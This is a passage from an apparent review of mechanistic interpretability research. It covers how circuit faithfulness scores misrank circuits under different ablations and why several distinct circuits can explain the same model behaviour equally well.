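Their first experiment used no search method. They took each published or built-in circuit, which they call the reference, and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others from outside the circuit. On Greater-Than, F misranked 4.4% of pairs of edited circuits under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is about as accurate as chance. When F misranked a pair under zero ablation, choosing the circuit with the better F score gave a Q that was on average 25.5 percentage points lower than choosing the other. Zero ablation wasn't always the worst choice. When they compared edited circuits with the reference on the indirect object task, F misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation and only 3.9% under zero ablation.

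They then compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and two other search methods, ACDC and Edge-SP. ACDC deletes edges one at a time and keeps those that matter, while Edge-SP learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. They ran each method 30 times per task and cut every circuit to the size of the reference. On the four tasks with published circuits, resample ablation gave misranking rates of 13.2% for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG.

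Scores based on the logit difference and the probability difference had similar rates overall. Across the three kinds of ablation, all three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or 8.5%. The scores all come from the same runs with the same replacement values, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Geng and colleagues blame misleading scores on context distortion, their term for the way ablation changes the inputs to a circuit's components. A circuit may score well because it copes with these changes, even though it reproduces less of the network's normal behaviour than a rival does.

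To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that F had misranked on both the validation and the held-out prompts, with a difference in Q of at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the normal signals on some of the excluded connections. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random choices of connections to restore, and counted a success only if the same choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 pairs, it worked at the smallest level of restoration they tried, typically 17 connections into a single component.

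### How serious the misrankings are

The rates are high, but they count a pair as misranked however small the difference in Q. The table also gives the share of all pairs in which the circuit ranked higher by F has a Q at least five points lower than the other's. This share is calculated from the counts Geng and colleagues publish for the four tasks with published circuits.

| Circuits compared | Ablation used for F | Pairs misranked | Pairs misranked at a cost of 5 points or more |
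|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by hand-set rules | Resample | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% |
| | Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| Found by search | Resample | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| | Mean | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| | Zero | 41.2% | 9.5% |

Under resample ablation, the median loss from a misranking among the search results was 0.67 points. On three of the four tasks, each circuit gave 300 held-out answers (100 prompts with three different replacement prompts each), so this is a difference of two answers, which another 100 prompts could easily reverse. Near-ties probably also help explain why EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate. Its circuits for Greater-Than average 99.7% on Q, which leaves little room for real differences between them.

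Some reversals would remain even with unlimited data, because F and Q measure different things. Suppose the network gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 90% and 10%. The first circuit almost matches the network, with a divergence of 0.0008, but gives the wrong name the higher probability. The second has a divergence of 0.49 but gives the right name the higher probability. F therefore ranks the first circuit higher, while Q ranks the second higher, and both rankings are valid. Geng and colleagues accept that the two measures can differ in this way and ask only whether the losses are large in practice. The losses are mostly not large for search results under resample ablation.

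The losses are larger under zero ablation, but this comparison depends on the choice of Q as the standard. Every circuit needs something in place of the parts it leaves out, and Q uses resampled values, so it is a second ablation test and not a measurement of the circuit in its natural surroundings. More disagreement is therefore to be expected in the zero rows, which compare two different kinds of test, than in the resample rows, which compare two of the same kind. If Q had used zero ablation, F under resample ablation might well have looked like the unreliable one.

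Q also fails to identify the right mechanism when it is known. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG's circuits have a higher average Q than the built-in circuit, and on the tenth they tie. The margins are at most 2.5 points, but a measure that could identify the true mechanism should not repeatedly give the built-in circuit a lower score. Published circuits are not a safe standard either. The one for Python documentation matches the network's answers only 34% of the time, and three of the four search methods score higher on average. A method whose circuits overlapped closely with that one would be reproducing a poor explanation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a failure to rank behaviour, and that a circuit can match the network's outputs without using its mechanism.

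The restoration experiment shows that signals from outside a circuit can decide which of two rival circuits ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that these signals *distort* the ranking. Restoring signals brings both circuits closer to the full network, which narrows the gap between them, and the search could try many choices of signals to find one that reversed the ranking. Geng and colleagues didn't run a matched control in which the same search tries to spoil 100 correct rankings. If that search succeeded about as often, the 96 repairs would show only that close rankings are easy to reverse.

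The problem is narrower than the headline rates suggest, but it still matters when choosing between circuits. A ranking under one ablation can be almost useless for predicting behaviour under another, even when the circuits are the same size and the rest of the test is unchanged. Better search can't fix this, because the better circuit is already among the candidates. Even when both tests use the same ablation, a small lead in F is a poor guide to which circuit will agree with the network more often on new prompts, although serious mistakes are rare.

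### Reporting several scores

One response is to evaluate circuits with several measures instead of one. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library that runs thirteen search methods and evaluates their circuits with six diagnostics. They chose to use several diagnostics because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. The library stores every method's output in the same format, so researchers can run the same checks on rival circuits without writing new code for each pair.

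Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the ranking of two circuit-finding methods can change with the score used. Besides faithfulness, they scored each circuit on removal (the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is noised) and specificity (the removal score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks). Over 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka attribution beat JuntaLearner's default version on faithfulness in eight, but lost on removal in 12 and on specificity in 13. They attribute this to training, since Matryoshka attribution learns by ablating everything outside the circuit, which is what faithfulness tests, while JuntaLearner learns by ablating the circuit itself.

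The specificity score also made visible a problem that the removal score did not. On four of five tasks in one Qwen model, removing the circuits found by a version of EAP-IG destroyed the target behaviour about as well as removing those found by any other method. But on three of the five tasks, removing them damaged the model's other abilities even more than the target behaviour. The method often ranked the same heads highest on different tasks.

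A panel doesn't choose a winner, and averaging its scores would hide the disagreement that it exists to reveal. What to do depends on which scores disagree:

- If one circuit wins on CPR and the other on CMD, at least one of them overshoots. For explaining the network, CMD is the better guide.
- If the winner changes with the ablation, neither circuit is better in general, only for the question that a particular ablation answers.
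- If one circuit wins when kept and the other when removed, the choice depends on its use. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour needs the circuit whose removal does the most specific damage, which may not be the one that performs best alone.
- If a paired comparison can't separate the two, they are tied on that score, and its ranking shouldn't count.

Researchers can also look for prompts on which the two circuits give different answers and check which answer the intact network gives. Most prompts in a standard test set are easy for both circuits, so they can't distinguish them. A few hundred prompts on which the circuits disagree would be more useful for ranking them than thousands on which they agree, as long as the result also holds under a second ablation.

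## When different circuits score equally well

Two circuits can tie because there are too few prompts to separate them, in which case more prompts will break the tie. They can also tie because the test can't tell them apart, however many prompts researchers use. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of networks.

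The paper describes any interpretability task by three choices: the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations allowed, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error. For circuits, the usual question is what the network outputs on each prompt.

### Two routes to the same answer

The paper's example is the redundant network from earlier, with its two components now called A and B. Each component copies the input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is Y = A OR B, so Y always equals X. Ablating a component sets it to 0.

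Faithfulness alone can't separate the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}. With B ablated, Y equals A, which equals X, so {A} is perfectly faithful. The same is true of {B} and {A, B}. Only the empty circuit fails, and it does so whenever X is 1. More data wouldn't break the tie, because there are only two possible inputs and all three circuits are right on both.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that includes everything the network uses, and still leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so no criterion that treats them alike can break the tie.

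Interventions on single components break the tie. In this table, "X" means that the output equals the input.

| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

The circuit {B} leaves out A, so it predicts that setting A to 1 will change nothing. But the network then outputs 1 even when X is 0. Only {A, B} matches the network in every row.

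Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. But in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, especially if some routes are active only in certain contexts. Until researchers find such interventions, the paper recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one. It adds that reporting them all matters even to someone who believes the network runs one true algorithm, because they still need evidence to identify it.

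### Counting every explanation in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how often different circuits score equally well in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit and every way of labelling a circuit's neurons as logic gates.

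A search for circuits found 85 that answered perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. Each had 536 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that passed every interchange test. It found another 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median number of labelled circuits was 38 with two neurons per layer and 910,000 with five, even though the researchers counted only the sparser circuits. None of these networks had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid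 circuits.

Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. A circuit and a copy of it with one useless connection added count as two explanations. In one example, a neuron reads from a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are on) and a NOR gate (on only when both are off). Its activation fits both the label "OR" and the label "copy of the NAND gate". The labels would disagree only if NAND were off and NOR were on, which no input can produce.

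Other ambiguities are more serious. One neuron in the same example has three activation levels, corresponding to zero, one or two inputs being on. It counts as NAND or as NOR depending on where the researcher sets the threshold between "off" and "on".

### Circuits with few edges in common

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used a method that learns which edges to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. They set the values carried by edges outside the circuit to zero.

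On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 2% for random circuits of those sizes. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and were at least 91% accurate. Without the penalty, two indirect object circuits from different random starts overlapped by 18.5%.

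Chen and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is responsible for the behaviour, but their results also suggest a common core. Twenty circuits found in repeated searches all shared the same 11 edges, whereas 20 random circuits of the same size as these would almost certainly share none. A circuit of 11 shared edges was over 90% accurate by itself.

Removing either of the two 100% circuits also lowered accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although over 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. If the two circuits worked independently, the remaining one should have preserved the behaviour. Either the shared edges are essential, or other parts of the network interfere once one circuit is removed.

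The smallest circuit they found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The circuit produced the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these edges from the intact network left accuracy above 99%, so none is indispensable, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

This circuit may work only because of the ablation. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With zeros in its query and key inputs, it attends equally to every word. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. This would give the right answer without any of the steps that normally direct the head's attention.

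### Why rivals might be common

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument, which assumes that the effects of edges add up. Suppose a network has 20 edges, each of which adds between 0 and 1 to the output. There are 184,756 circuits of 10 edges, and their outputs all lie between 0 and 10. Rounded to the nearest thousandth, these outputs can take only 10,001 values, so many circuits must have nearly the same output. With enough circuits, some of those with nearly the same output will have few edges in common. If the network's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small differences in output won't change that answer.

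This argument shows that some circuits must resemble each other, but those circuits may be bad ones. The theorem assumes that the circuits' outputs stay close to the network's, and that there are two sets of edges with matching effects and little overlap. It therefore explains how rival circuits could arise, but only the experiments can show that they do. The assumption that effects are additive is also doubtful for GPT-2 small, because its heads interact strongly on this task.

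### Different edges, same accuracy

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which a prompt repeats a five-word sequence and the model must give the word that followed the sequence the first time. It used five kinds of prompt, including some with only rare words and others with only common ones.

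The circuits differed a lot, even between searches on the same kind of prompt. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three searches. Yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's prompts as on its own.

Edges found in the circuits for at least three of the five kinds of prompt accounted for nearly all of the performance in the four larger models. Edges found in all five circuits recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Keeping only the edges that every circuit shares can therefore miss most of a mechanism, because each search may select a different one of several interchangeable edges.

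The researchers also added the edges found for only one kind of prompt to the edges shared by all kinds. If these edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly on that kind of prompt. The table shows the gain in accuracy for the largest model.

| Replacement for the missing edges | Gain on their own kind of prompt | Gain on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Another prompt's activation | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |
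| An average | 14.1 points | 9.3 points |
| Zero | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

With activations from another prompt, the edges helped almost equally on every kind of prompt. With average activations, they helped only two thirds as much on other kinds of prompt as on their own, though the difference was not statistically significant. The paper counts the tiny difference under zero ablation as evidence against specialisation, but the circuits barely worked in that test, so it could not have shown an advantage on their own kind of prompt. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the first row.

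A control experiment makes the result more credible. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their tests detected the difference.

The evidence that the circuits make the same mistakes is weaker. In the four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. The circuits' average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated.

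### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested small groups of neurons exhaustively. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but finding it requires first identifying the main character, Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, and the model then answered "Simba".

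A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them for 10 or 11 questions in each of three models. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. For some questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where the full group changed the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

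This can happen without redundancy like that of A and B. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so the 12 can be split into three separate sets that are each enough to change it. If the lead is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four.

The results are consistent with this explanation. Adding up the neurons' individual effects, with some scaling, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. Separate sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs testing on new data.

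### What a tie could mean

Two circuits with equal scores might be different samples of one mechanism, or the network might contain two mechanisms. The circuits might also differ in an important way that the score doesn't measure. Experiments could help distinguish these cases.

| Meaning of the tie | Result of removing one circuit | Result of a stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | The behaviour fails, and so does the other circuit | The circuits stay tied and make the same errors |
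| Two mechanisms | The behaviour largely survives until both are gone | Each circuit fails when researchers intervene on the other |
| A weak score | Either result is possible | One circuit falls behind |

The copying task best fits the first case, although the missing evidence on errors leaves some doubt. The name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small are closer to the second case, because the network can still largely do the task without the name movers but does much worse when the backups are removed too.

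Weak scoring probably explains part of the result in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. When Chen and colleagues used a search that rewarded only choosing the right name, the least similar pair of indirect object circuits overlapped by 6%. When the same search rewarded matching the network's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. They attribute the increase to edges that affect the rest of the output and not the task. Even so, the stricter standard allowed less variation among circuits, although two circuits with a 34% overlap still differ in most of their edges.

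### Rival circuits in a regulatory filing

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk AI systems. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts who used circuits to do this would produce the same documentation.

Mahale varied seven choices that differ across published work: the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations run on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers do most of the computation and how widely it is spread.

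Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and the statements mentioned only the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

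This disagreement would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable samples of one mechanism, so Mahale recorded which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

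That is true of the whole collection, but many of these circuits do not score equally well. Their average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size, and guessing gives 50%. About a third of them had only 10 edges. Two circuits that barely beat guessing will get different prompts right, whatever mechanism the network uses. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges did give the same statement, but so did random circuits that large.

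Mahale proposes that a company should file a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it. The most lenient version requires 80%, almost twice the share that the most common statement received. The rule spares regulators from deciding which analysis is correct. It would test the explanation better if every circuit first had to meet a minimum standard of faithfulness, because a company couldn't then blame disagreement on circuits that nobody would have filed.
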